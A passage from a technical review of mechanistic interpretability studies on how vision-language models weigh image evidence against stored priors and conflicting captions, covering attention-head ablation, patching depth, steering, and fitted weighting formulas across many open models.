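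This procedure classified 2.5–4.8% of each model's heads, most of them in the second half of the network. The percentage itself means little, because a cutoff of this kind tends to select a few per cent of heads whatever they do. In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. The selection was stable, however, when the researchers repeated it 25 times, each time leaving out a fifth of one model's items. They got exactly the same promoting heads 19 times.

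Ablation gives better evidence that the heads affect the answer. The researchers set the output of all promoting heads at the answer position to zero and counted how often each kind of answer changed to the competing one.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually" under conflict | Items analysed | Promoting heads | Knowledge-based answers flipped | Image-based answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
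| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4% | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6% | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly named the picture's colour even when the question asked for the usual colour. Removing the suppressing heads had much less effect, flipping at most 19.2% of knowledge-based answers. MLPs mattered less than heads in all five models, but the gap was small in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where removing the promoting MLPs flipped 74.0% of knowledge-based answers. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that MLPs amplify stored knowledge after the heads have selected it.

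The models differ in how much they depend on any one head. In the smaller PaliGemma model, removing a single head in layer 15 flipped 58.7% of knowledge-based answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%. Of the Qwen answers that changed when the whole group of heads was removed, 85.5% did not change when the heads were removed one at a time.

Lietzow and colleagues describe the promoting heads as both necessary and sufficient for knowledge-based answers, but their patching results support only necessity. Copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped 26.9–74.0% of answers, which shows that the knowledge-based answer depended on that head's normal output. Copying in the other direction tests sufficiency, and it flipped only 0.0–2.6% of answers. A single head's output is therefore rarely enough to make the model answer with the usual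 colour when the question is about the picture.

The ablation also lacks a comparison with random heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) argues that a clean causal test needs random sets of heads, matched by depth and drawn many times. The image-based answers are a partial substitute, since they would probably have changed too if the ablation had simply damaged the model. However, this comparison is only fair if both kinds of answer start with equally large margins. For example, if the "usually" question had a margin of +1 and the "here" question had −6, a disturbance that shifted each margin two logits towards the opposite answer would flip the first answer (to −1) but not the second (at −4).

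Knowledge-based answers may well be less stable. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT about the colour of most objects of a kind, its preference switched between the two colours from layer to layer on 58% of items, but it rarely switched to the usual colour when they asked about the object in the picture. Comparing how much the logit margin changes for each kind of answer would show how much of the asymmetry comes from this difference in stability.

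### Routing heads and writing heads

Lietzow and colleagues then asked how the classified heads affect the answer. For each head, they added up the attention from the answer position to all image tokens and compared the totals for the two questions. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the total was on average 0.19 to 0.24 higher for the "here" question, so the "usually" question moves about a fifth of a head's attention from the image to the text.

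PaliGemma's heads did not shift in this way. They kept between 0.5 and 0.9 of their attention on the image for both questions, yet removing them flipped more knowledge-based answers than in any other family. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that in PaliGemma the content of the attended tokens changes rather than the amount of attention. This is plausible because a head's output can change while its attention weights stay the same. But the measurement adds up attention over all image tokens, so it would not detect a shift within the image, such as from the strawberry to the white background.

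Lietzow and colleagues tested whether heads add colour words directly. They subtracted each head's output in the "usually" run from its output in the "here" run and passed the difference through the output matrix, as in the logit lens. In every model, a few heads in late layers put the picture's colour among the top 20 words on more than 80% of items. They call these writing heads. Most of the other classified heads did this on almost no items, although patching had shown that they influence the answer. They call these routing heads, because they seem to work by changing the information that later components receive.

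In the blue strawberry example, a routing head in the middle of the network might respond to the word "usually" by taking less information from the image tokens. A writing head some layers later would then add less of "blue" to the residual stream at the answer position. This account fits the measurements but doesn't explain where "red" comes from. The 80% figure is for the colour in the picture, so it doesn't show that the writing heads supply the usual colour. "Red" may come from the MLPs, which earlier work links to factual recall, or from heads that this test does not identify.

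### Is the image the default?

The heads in the main experiment have outputs that differ between the two questions, which may explain why they matter most for obeying the word "usually". Lietzow and colleagues therefore repeated the search, keeping the question fixed and switching the picture between the ordinary and recoloured versions, which should find heads that carry the colour in the picture. The new search classified a similar share of heads, 1.6–5.8%, and 61% of them had also been classified in the main experiment. Removing the promoting heads found in the new search had very different effects.

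| Model | Knowledge-based answers flipped | Image-based answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues point out that even the highest figure for image-based answers, 40.6%, is well below the 68–96% of knowledge-based answers that flipped in the main experiment. They conclude that image-based answers are more robust under both contrasts. But the asymmetry reverses in the Qwen and LLaVA models, where the ablation now affects image-based answers far more than knowledge-based ones. These models also rely on particular heads to report what is in the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell, who studied eleven models, likewise reversed 4–25% of image-based answers on seven of eight architectures by removing 20 heads. Image-based answers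 do seem harder to overturn, but they are not simply the default when no head affects the choice.

More seriously, the promoting heads may carry the instruction rather than weigh the two sources. The main experiment uses the same picture in both runs and changes only the question. A head that passes on "the user wants the usual colour" would get high restoration scores. Removing it would leave the model with an ordinary question about the colour of an object in a picture, and the model would name the colour shown. On this reading, the image is the default only in the sense that people who ask about a picture normally want to know what is in it.

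Results for LLaVA-NeXT support this reading. When the two runs differed in the question, Lietzow and colleagues could flip half of the model's knowledge-based answers by replacing the state of the answer position at layer 12. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the same dataset but varied the picture. They patched each model near the layer where the logit lens first shows the picture's colour ahead (around layer 13 in LLaVA-NeXT). Replacing only the state of the answer position flipped 0–1% of answers across nine models. Replacing the states at all positions flipped 60–84%, and nearly all of that effect came from the image tokens. At this depth, the answer position already seems to hold the type of question, while the colour that decides the answer is still at the image tokens.

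Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry they found may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts. They propose an experiment that asks both questions about both versions of the picture. If the heads settle conflicts, they should matter more for the "usually" question about a recoloured picture than the separate effects of the question and the picture would predict. If they only carry the instruction, there should be no extra effect.

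The researchers repeated the main experiment on a different kind of conflict. They rewrote 42 items from a collection of odd images that Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) prepared for *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. One image shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the answer is "sand" based on the image and "snow" based on stored knowledge. The researchers found most of the same promoting heads again, including 19 of 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and all 12 in the larger PaliGemma model. Removing the promoting heads flipped 38.1–59.3% of knowledge-based answers and 3.7–14.3% of image-based ones.

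The replication is good evidence that the heads are not specific to colour, but weaker evidence for the asymmetry, because only 17 to 33 items per model produced a conflict. The LLaVA-NeXT result is eight flipped answers against three, out of 21, which is not statistically significant. The replication also used two differently worded questions about the same picture, one with "generally" and one with "here". Such a test would find heads that carry the instruction just as reliably as heads that weigh evidence.

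In their steering experiments, Golovanevsky and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for the two types of question and added it at the last position of the prompt. On colour questions that the models had got wrong, this changed 90–94% of answers from the usual colour to the picture's colour, but only 46–57% in the other direction. The imbalance agrees with Lietzow and colleagues' results, but the same reservation applies because these vectors also come from a difference in wording.

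Ortu and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling the model whether to use the image or its stored knowledge. Fact-checking prompts rarely specify this either, so their setting is closer to a fact-check. In one example, they paired an image of a wolf howling at the sun with the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT preferred the knowledge-based word, such as "moon", on only 27% of items, so it usually followed the image here too.

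Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to identify 20 heads that favoured the image's word and 20 that favoured the knowledge-based word, mostly in the final layers. The image-favouring heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, and the knowledge-favouring heads less than 30%. The researchers then weakened the image-favouring heads' attention to the image and, at the same time, strengthened the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text. This raised the share of knowledge-based answers from 27% to 74%, while the reverse change lowered it to 16%. Changing 100 random heads in the same way made little difference.

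The net shift towards knowledge equals about 64% of the answers that had followed the image, and the net shift towards the image equals about 41% of those that had followed knowledge. Unlike removing heads, this intervention strengthens one source while weakening the other. Still, it overturned most of LLaVA-NeXT's image-based answers, which suggests that those answers depend on particular heads.

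## The same choice in eight model architectures

Vankadaru and DuTell also let the model choose between the image and its stored knowledge, and they study this choice in eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They count eight architectures rather than the five routes described earlier, because they separate the Q-Former from the resampler and treat two variants of projected image tokens as distinct categories. One variant is Gemma-3, which pools each image into 256 tokens. The other is LFM2-VL, whose language model is mostly convolutional, with attention in only 8 of its 30 layers.

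### Image wins and prior wins

Each item pairs an unusual picture with a question or a statement to complete. There are 2,320 items from four sources, but most results come from WHOOPS, the collection of odd synthetic images that Ortu and colleagues adapted. The researchers first run each model without the picture and keep an item only if the model prefers the expected answer, such as "parrot" for the bird on a pirate's shoulder. This leaves 391 to 425 of the 500 WHOOPS items per model. They then add the picture, which in this example shows an eagle, and compare the total log-probabilities of the two answers. If "eagle" scores higher, they call the result an image win, and otherwise a prior win. For experiments on the model's internals, they use the margin between the first tokens of "eagle" and "parrot" and count a decision as reversed when that margin changes sign.

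The models followed the image in between 64% (Emu3) and 82% (Idefics2) of the WHOOPS conflicts. When a blank grey image replaced the picture, the three LLaVA models no longer gave 90–99% of these answers, so the answers depended on what the picture showed. The share of conflicts in which models follow the image varies a lot with the material, so any claim that they do so by default should specify the dataset. The share was above 95% for recoloured objects, but it ranged from 24% to 76% on ViLP, a benchmark of questions about unlikely scenes, where four of seven models followed their prior more often than the image.

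### Clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell explain these outcomes with two quantities, the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (prior strength) + c

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Clarity is 1 for the original image and falls to 1 / (1 + σ²) when the researchers blur it with radius σ. A similar formula applies to added noise. Prior strength is the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model gets no image, relative to the median item. The weights a and b come from a logistic regression for each model.

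In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. If the image has a 73% chance of winning on an item, the log-odds are about 1.0. A blur of radius 8 reduces clarity to 1/65, whose logarithm is −4.2, so the log-odds fall by 1.3 and the chance drops to 43%. A prior two logits stronger would lower the chance on the clear image to 64%, and both changes together would lower it to 32%. The formula underestimates the effect of the strongest blur, which reduced this model's actual share of image wins from 73% to 36%.

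Because the terms add up, blurring the image reduces its contribution to the log-odds by the same amount whether the prior is weak or strong. A model could instead ignore the image when the prior is strong. The researchers tested for such a dependence by adding a term that lets the effect of clarity vary with the prior. In 11 of 13 fits, the term stayed within limits they had set in advance, and it did not improve predictions.

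Both weights are reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3, the interval for the prior's weight just includes zero. Twelve further models gave the same signs. The two terms explain only 3–10% of the deviance on held-out items, meaning that the formula predicts them only slightly better than the average rate of image wins does, and its AUROC is 0.60 to 0.71. A user who knows that a picture is blurry and the prior is strong could expect more errors over many images but could not tell which answers were wrong.

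The prior seems to come partly from word frequencies. In five models, it was stronger when the expected answer more often followed the same words in a large collection of web text, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 after controlling for how common the answers are. The researchers also changed the prior directly in the three LLaVA models by putting a sentence before the statement. Calling the image unusual raised the share of image wins from about 74% to between 76% and 79%. Stating the expected answer lowered it to between 16% and 19%. That drop is several times larger than expected from the measured change in the prior, so a claim in the prompt does more than strengthen the prior.

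The effect of clarity also depends on whether the image is degraded before or after resizing. LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels. When the researchers blurred the full-size picture, the shrinking removed most of the difference between the blurred and sharp versions, and the clarity weight was close to zero. The weight rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they blurred the picture after resizing. Someone who judges the flood photograph by how sharp it looks on screen could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much detail the model receives.

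### The object that contradicts the prior

Most of the image's influence comes from the object that contradicts the expectation. The researchers outlined this object with a segmentation model and edited it separately from the rest of the image. Blurring the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits in ten models, while greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13 logits. Restoring only the object in a heavily blurred image raised the share of image wins by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested.

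The researchers predicted that sharpening the object in a clear picture or raising its contrast would produce more image wins, but it did not in any of the nine models. Cropping the picture to the object made the results worse in eight of them. The crop corrected 13–29% of prior wins but lost 7–19% of image wins, which are far more numerous. Zooming in on the shop sign might therefore correct one verdict but make others wrong, unless the user already knows which verdicts were wrong.

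### The depth at which the evidence arrives

To find the layers where this evidence reaches the answer position, the researchers make a greyscale copy of each picture, which removes some of the evidence and lowers the margin. They then run the model on the colour picture and replace its hidden states in one band of layers with those from the greyscale run, either at the image tokens or at the answer position. Suppose the margin is 3.0 in colour and 2.0 in greyscale. If replacing the states in one band lowers the margin to 2.2, that band has reproduced 80% of the drop. The researchers repeat this for eight bands and call the result a band map.

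In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching the image tokens in the first band reproduced the whole drop, while patching them in the fifth, sixth and last bands reproduced 79%, 45% and 7% of it. Patching the answer position in the same four bands reproduced 0%, 32%, 71% and 98%. The two curves cross at 58% of the network's depth. This depth is informative, but the curves had to cross somewhere, because all later image information derives from the image tokens in the first band, and the logits depend only on the answer position at the end.

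| How the image enters | Model | Image wins | Crossing depth | Image wins reversed by removing 20 heads | Reversed by removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 73.6% | 57% | 11.8% | 0.0–0.7% |
| Projected tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4% | 58% | 10.5% | 0.0–1.4% |
| Projected tokens | BakLLaVA-7B | 74.3% | 59% | 14.7% | 0.7–3.3% |
| Projected tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8% | 73% | 7.3% | 1.8–2.4% |
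| Projected tokens, pooled | Gemma-3-12B | 80.6% | 59% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Projected tokens, convolutional language model | LFM2-VL-3B | 77.1% | 66% | 21.1% | 0.0–1.3% |
| Q-Former | InstructBLIP-7B | 78.7% | 55% | 8.7% | 0.0–1.9% |
| Resampler | Idefics2-8B | 81.6% | 57% | 4.1% | 0.0–2.4% |
| Cross-attention | Llama-3.2-11B | 74.5% | 53% | 6.5% | 0.0–1.9% |
| Raw patches | Fuyu-8B | 67.5% | 74% | 11.5% | 0.0–0.8% |
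| Discrete tokens | Emu3-Chat | 64.1% | 68% | 25.2% | 0.7–6.5% |

The crossing comes earliest in Llama-3.2 and latest in Fuyu. Architecture alone doesn't explain this order. Fuyu may cross late because it has no image encoder and has to process the image in its own early layers, but Qwen2.5-VL crosses almost as late with the same basic architecture as the LLaVA models. Size also matters, since InstructBLIP crosses at 55% with 7 billion parameters and at 45% with 13 billion. Three of the eight architectures are each represented by a single model, so training data and size could explain their differences as well as architecture does.

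The ranking also depends on what the researchers patch in. On ViLP, they replaced the greyscale copy with another picture of the same scene showing the expected object. With this picture, the crossings occurred between 59% and 82% of network depth, and Llama-3.2 moved from first to fifth among the eight models. With a blurred copy, the crossings came slightly earlier than with greyscale. The evidence probably arrives somewhere between the middle of the network and its last fifth, but no architecture has one fixed crossing point.

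LFM2-VL shows the clearest sign of an architectural effect. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the influence of its image tokens dropped in steps at the attention layers and stayed almost level across the convolutional layers between them. One would expect this if attention carries nearly all the image information that reaches the answer.

The experiments with paired pictures also measured how much of the information travels through the question's tokens. Patching those tokens alone reproduced at most 4% of the difference between the two pictures in Fuyu, but up to 60% in Gemma-3. So both the direct route and the text route exist, but their shares vary by model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching reproduced at most 23%, less than the knockout results of Zhang and colleagues would suggest. The task may be one reason, since naming an unexpected object is close to the object recognition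 that Salazar and colleagues found on the direct route in Qwen3-VL.

### Removing heads and amplifying them

Vankadaru and DuTell next look for the heads that directly raise the score of the image's answer. They project each head's output at the answer position onto the difference between the two answers' rows in the output matrix, which measures how much the head directly raises the score of "eagle" relative to "parrot". They select the 20 highest-scoring heads using half of the conflicts, then replace those heads' outputs with average values when testing the other half. In seven of the eight architectures, this reversed the 4–25% of image wins mentioned earlier, whereas replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%.

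The method failed in Gemma-3, where half of the selected heads were in the first layer. Ranking heads by the estimated effect of removing them worked better. It selected heads in the second half of the network, and removing them reversed 7.4% of image wins, while removing random heads reversed at most 2.5%. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, however, removing the heads selected this way reversed only 3 of 160 image wins.

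Most image wins survived the removal in every model, even in Emu3, where about 75% did. The exact share varies with the procedure. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an earlier procedure that selected heads and counted decisions differently reversed 1.3% of image wins instead of 10.5%, though the margin fell by nearly the same amount, 0.95 and 0.88 logits. The effect on the margin is therefore a more dependable finding than the number of changed answers, which depends on how the researchers count them.

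These heads also affect the answer when there is no conflict. The researchers repeated the experiments on WHOOPS items where the model already preferred the image's answer without seeing the image. Removing the heads lowered the margin by 0.42 to 1.58 logits on these items, compared with 0.71 to 2.01 on conflicts, and the crossing depth differed between the two sets by at most 6 percentage points in nine models. These results count against Ortu and colleagues' conclusion that heads selected in much the same way are specific to conflicts, although the crossing comparison uses only 19 to 51 no-conflict items per model. If the results hold, a model that answers "parrot" has processed the image normally, but the image's contribution was too small to overcome the prior.

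Amplifying the heads should then increase image wins. The researchers tripled the amount by which each selected head's output differed from its average, and this corrected 12–33% of prior wins on held-out WHOOPS items in nine models. The method did not generalize reliably to ViLP, where the selected heads beat random heads in only five of the nine models and the amplification lost 3–12% of the image wins.

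Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that weakening the image's influence is much easier than strengthening it. The head experiments are weak evidence for this, because amplification reversed a larger percentage of prior wins than removal did of image wins. Removal reversed more cases in total only because image wins are more common. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removal reversed 15 of 143 image wins (10%), and amplification reversed 8 of 57 prior wins (14%). Tripling a head's output and deleting it are also changes of different sizes.

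Other experiments support the conclusion better. No edit to a clear picture raised the share of image wins, but damaging the object lowered it. In the three LLaVA models, deleting the 256 directions along which the image tokens vary most reversed 34–42% of image wins and only 3–5% of prior wins. Deleting random directions had almost no effect.

### Photographs, closed models and failed predictions

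The three LLaVA models were also tested on NaturalBench, whose real photographs are closer to what a fact-checker sees. Each yes-or-no question comes with two photographs that require opposite answers, so the answer a model gives without an image is right for one and wrong for the other. The models were 22 to 37 percentage points less accurate on the photograph that contradicted this answer.

One finding that carried over was that the logit lens, applied about 60% of the way through the network, predicted whether the final answer would agree with the photograph. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98 once the researchers had corrected for each model's general preference for "yes" or "no". The object's special role did not carry over, since turning the object grey moved the margin about as much as turning everything else grey, though the object regained some of its advantage when a question concerned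 only one thing. Steering attention towards the object changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points on photographs that conflicted with the model's expectation. Adding a vector to the image tokens raised accuracy on those photographs by 3 to 14 points but lowered it by 3 to 12 points on photographs that agreed with the expectation, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

The researchers explain the difference by the kind of prior involved. Without a photograph, these models mostly give a habitual "yes" or "no" that has little to do with knowledge about the object. A fact-checking model that habitually answers "refuted" would be in a similar position, so its errors may resemble those on NaturalBench more than those in the pirate's parrot example. However, the band maps come only from WHOOPS and ViLP, so they don't show when evidence from a news photograph would arrive.

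The researchers could test only the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, because patching needs access to hidden states. Blur and noise made all three models less likely to follow the image. The evidence on priors is thin. The prior's weight was reliably positive in only one model when the researchers borrowed the prior from open models, and indistinguishable from zero when they used Gemini's own. There were also few overrides to study, since each model followed the prior over the clear picture on only two to four of the 41 to 58 items where the researchers had outlined the object.

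Vankadaru and DuTell list 19 tests whose criteria they fixed before the run. Two were met on every model, seven failed, seven had mixed results across models, and three could not be completed. Sharpening the object and amplifying heads as a correction both failed, as did the prediction that the object would outweigh its surroundings in real photographs. Some of the main positive findings are in the mixed group, including the additive formula's success on held-out items and the equal crossing depth with and without a conflict. One of the two successes is partly retrospective, because the researchers added its criterion after seeing results for three models. A separate prediction, that every model would cross between 55% and 70% of depth, was also wrong. The evidence for the broad pattern is stronger than the evidence for precise numbers on any one architecture.

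### Two studies, two sets of heads

Lietzow and colleagues and Vankadaru and DuTell both find that models usually follow the image when it conflicts with stored knowledge, at least for recoloured objects and WHOOPS pictures. The attention heads identified in the two studies seem to have opposite functions. Removing the heads Lietzow and colleagues found makes models stop relying on stored knowledge, while removing those Vankadaru and DuTell found makes them stop relying on the image.

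The two results are compatible because the teams searched for different things. Lietzow and colleagues varied the question, which favours heads that respond to the instruction. Vankadaru and DuTell kept the wording neutral and chose heads by how directly they promote the answer the image supports. The heads they chose resemble the writing heads that Lietzow and colleagues found in late layers. Vankadaru and DuTell describe the two sets as complementary, but they did not compare them head by head.

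The teams disagree about how the prior wins. Lietzow and colleagues think a few heads actively override the image. Vankadaru and DuTell think no special override is needed, because the prior wins whenever the image adds too little to the margin. Vankadaru and DuTell also looked for directions at the answer position that carry only the prior. They found none in the three LLaVA models, where the directions that carried the prior also carried the image's evidence. In the same experiment, setting 256 random directions to their average reversed 5–7% of prior wins but only 1–3% of image wins. This fits the earlier suspicion that answers from stored knowledge are less stable, though this effect could account for only a small part of the 68–96% that Lietzow and colleagues report.

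Researchers could test this directly by adding a neutral wording and the second set of heads to the experiment that Lietzow and colleagues propose. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would suit the test because both teams studied it. The researchers would show it ordinary and recoloured objects and ask about each with "here", with "usually" and with the neutral wording, an unfinished sentence that leaves the choice open. For every combination of object and wording, they would remove each set of heads and, for comparison, random heads from the same layers. They would record the change in the margin and the number of reversed answers.

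The most informative cases would be those where the model follows its prior on the neutral sentence. Recoloured objects produce few of these, so the test should also include WHOOPS and ViLP items. If the heads found by Lietzow and colleagues override the image, removing them should make many of these answers follow the image instead. If they only pass on the word "usually", removing them should change little, because the neutral sentence contains no such instruction. Removing the heads found by Vankadaru and DuTell should lower the image's margin under all three wordings, or at least whenever the model is using the picture.

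## When the text contradicts the picture

A false caption is part of the prompt, whereas the priors in the previous experiments came from the model's weights. Some models treat the two very differently. In Vankadaru and DuTell's tests, LLaVA-NeXT followed the picture in 73.6% of cases where a WHOOPS image conflicted with its stored knowledge. In *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (He, AL-Dweikat and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-v1.6, another name for LLaVA-NeXT, followed the picture in only 9.2% of cases where text in the prompt contradicted it.

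An earlier study, *Words or Vision* by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), described "blind faith in text". When a text was relevant to the question but inconsistent with the image, most models tended to answer from the text. Claude Haiku, for example, had a text-preference ratio of 87%. Open models were more biased towards text than proprietary ones, even when they did equally well on standard tests. But the label doesn't fit Qwen2-VL-7B, which followed the text in only 13% of cases when the text was correct and, oddly, in 29% when it was wrong.

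### Two models with opposite preferences

CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset built by He and colleagues, pairs images with statements that contradict them and includes verified correct answers. Its name refers to CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. Qwen2.5-VL followed the picture in 80.7% of these conflicts, about 70 percentage points more often than LLaVA-v1.6. On the WHOOPS conflicts, the two model families had differed by only 6 points. How often a model follows the picture over its own knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how often it will follow the picture over a caption.

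The researchers used contribution patching to find where visual information enters the computation. The name suggests a form of activation patching that replaces one component's contribution rather than the whole hidden state. They identified the connector, which they call the bridge module, as the causal entry point. This is a useful check on the method, but it is expected, because all image information in both models has to pass through the connector to reach the language model. The result doesn't explain why the models prefer different sources.

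The depth at which a model's answer forms may be more informative. Using the logit lens, He and colleagues found that LLaVA's answer forms in the middle of the network, while Qwen's switches sharply in the late layers. Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar difference on WHOOPS. Three quarters of the way through the network, the logit lens predicted LLaVA-NeXT's final choice with an AUROC of 0.85, but Qwen2.5-VL's with an AUROC of only 0.57, barely better than guessing. Qwen's answer might still form earlier in a way that the logit lens cannot detect.

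He and colleagues then replaced the output of the MLPs around the layers where each model's answer becomes fixed. This flipped 73.3% of the answers in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. They attribute the gap to the models' architectures, with the relevant computation concentrated in Qwen but distributed in LLaVA.

However, these percentages are shares of very different groups of answers. LLaVA followed the text in up to 90.8% of all conflicts and Qwen in at most 19.3%, so the intervention changed up to 21% of LLaVA's answers overall and up to 14% of Qwen's. Qwen usually follows the picture, so its text-based answers are exceptions and may have had small margins that were easy to reverse. Comparing how far the margins moved would show whether the architectures really differ.

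Further tests showed that the MLPs are necessary but not sufficient for the model to follow the text over the image. They reinforce language priors only when a conflicting text has activated those priors, so He and colleagues describe them as an amplifier rather than a switch. Lietzow and colleagues had suggested a similar role for MLPs in conflicts with stored knowledge.

The researchers could also push answers towards the picture or the text by adding an offset vector, without retraining the model. Their findings also held for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. But anyone using the vector for fact-checking would have to know in advance whether the picture or the text was right.

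### Heads that promote the picture or the caption

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) tested how four models with 7 billion parameters each handle captions that contradict the image. They told the models which source to use. For example, they might pair a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and ask either what is in the image or what the caption says. The images came from five collections.

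Accuracy fell in almost every case when the caption and picture disagreed, but the models did not always err toward the same source. When asked about the caption, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named what was in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL reported the picture correctly 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, where it mostly repeated the caption. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may be part of the reason.

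The models seemed to have the necessary information. On Pascal VOC, probes could decode both the object in the picture and the object in the caption after the early layers. A probe for whether the picture and caption matched approached 100% accuracy in the final layers. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports a decodable conflict signal in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision. The attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict and to resolving it diverged at different stages of the network. A model can therefore contain a usable signal that the caption is wrong and still answer from the caption.

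Hua and colleagues also grouped hidden states by similarity, without labels, and measured whether the groups matched the objects in the pictures or those in the captions. The better the groups matched the requested source, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the hidden states came from the last layer, just before the model computes its answer. A model that keeps answering "cat" is therefore likely to have similar states for all captions that mention cats.

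Their experiments on attention heads are more informative. They scaled the output of individual heads at Qwen2.5-VL's answer position, one at a time, by factors from −10 to 10. Some heads promoted the picture's answer and others the caption's, regardless of which source the question named. A third type, which they call router heads, promoted the answer from the named source. They used Pascal VOC to choose one head of each type, then amplified its output tenfold on all five collections. The table shows the accuracy on two of them.

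| Head amplified | Asked about the picture: Pascal VOC | Asked about the picture: CIFAR-10 | Asked about the caption: Pascal VOC | Asked about the caption: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 44.5% | 92.3% | 98.1% |
| Picture-promoting head | 96.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| Caption-promoting head | 73.5% | 24.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% |

A single head can considerably shift the balance between text and picture, although even a tenfold increase left the model wrong about most CIFAR-10 pictures. The router head probably matters less for fact-checking, because a fact-checking prompt rarely tells the model to report one source and ignore the other. Its function is similar to that of the heads that may carry the word "usually" in Lietzow and colleagues' experiments.

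### Weighing the text against the picture

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) offer a simple formula for whether a model follows the image or the text. They collected 2,765 conflicts between an image and a passage of text, using scanned documents, ordinary photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image to six degrees and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all. They then showed the resulting 36 versions of each conflict to four open models.

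They measured the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, so a positive number favours the text. They also measured these log-odds with only the text, with only the image and with neither. The last of these is the prior. Subtracting it from the text-only value gives the evidence from the text, and the evidence from the image follows in the same way. The formula for the combined input is:

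log-odds for the text's answer = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

Suppose that, in log-odds, the prior is 0, the text evidence is +3 and the image evidence is −2. An ideal observer who treats the two sources as independent would give both a weight of 1 and get +1, or a 73% chance of the text's answer. A model with a text weight of 0.6 and an image weight of 1 would get 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, or 45%. If blur halved the image evidence, the same model would get +0.8, or 69%, and would usually follow the text even though it gives the image more weight.

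The researchers estimated the two weights for each model and dataset from conflicts in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the log-odds for new conflicts in which both were degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that uses only the more decisive source explained 45–61%, and the formula with both weights fixed at 1 explained 48–72%. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other improved the fit by at most 0.1 percentage points.

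When the researchers degraded the inputs in other ways, by blacking out parts of the image and making the passage less relevant, the old weights still predicted the results almost as well as newly fitted ones.

On undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence in every model and dataset. This is unsurprising, since the passage states its answer while the model has to extract the other answer from the image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as images, which partly offset this advantage. Much of the apparent blind faith in text may therefore come from the strength of the text evidence rather than a bias in how models combine the sources.

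This formula predicts far more than Vankadaru and DuTell's formula for image and prior, which explained only 3–10% of the deviance, though the two studies measured fit differently. They also used different inputs. Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each image and each text affected the model on its own, while Vankadaru and DuTell represented the image only by its degree of blur or noise. Barua and colleagues' formula is harder to use, because it requires three extra runs and two known candidate answers. It also describes behaviour without identifying which components weigh the image against the text.

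### The balance depends on the task

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found in *Which Source Wins?* that making either the image or the text harder to read, while leaving the other clean, can have opposite effects on different tasks. In their arithmetic tests, they paired an image of one word problem with the text of a different problem. In their chart test, they paired each of 229 charts with a written report that supported a different answer to the same question.

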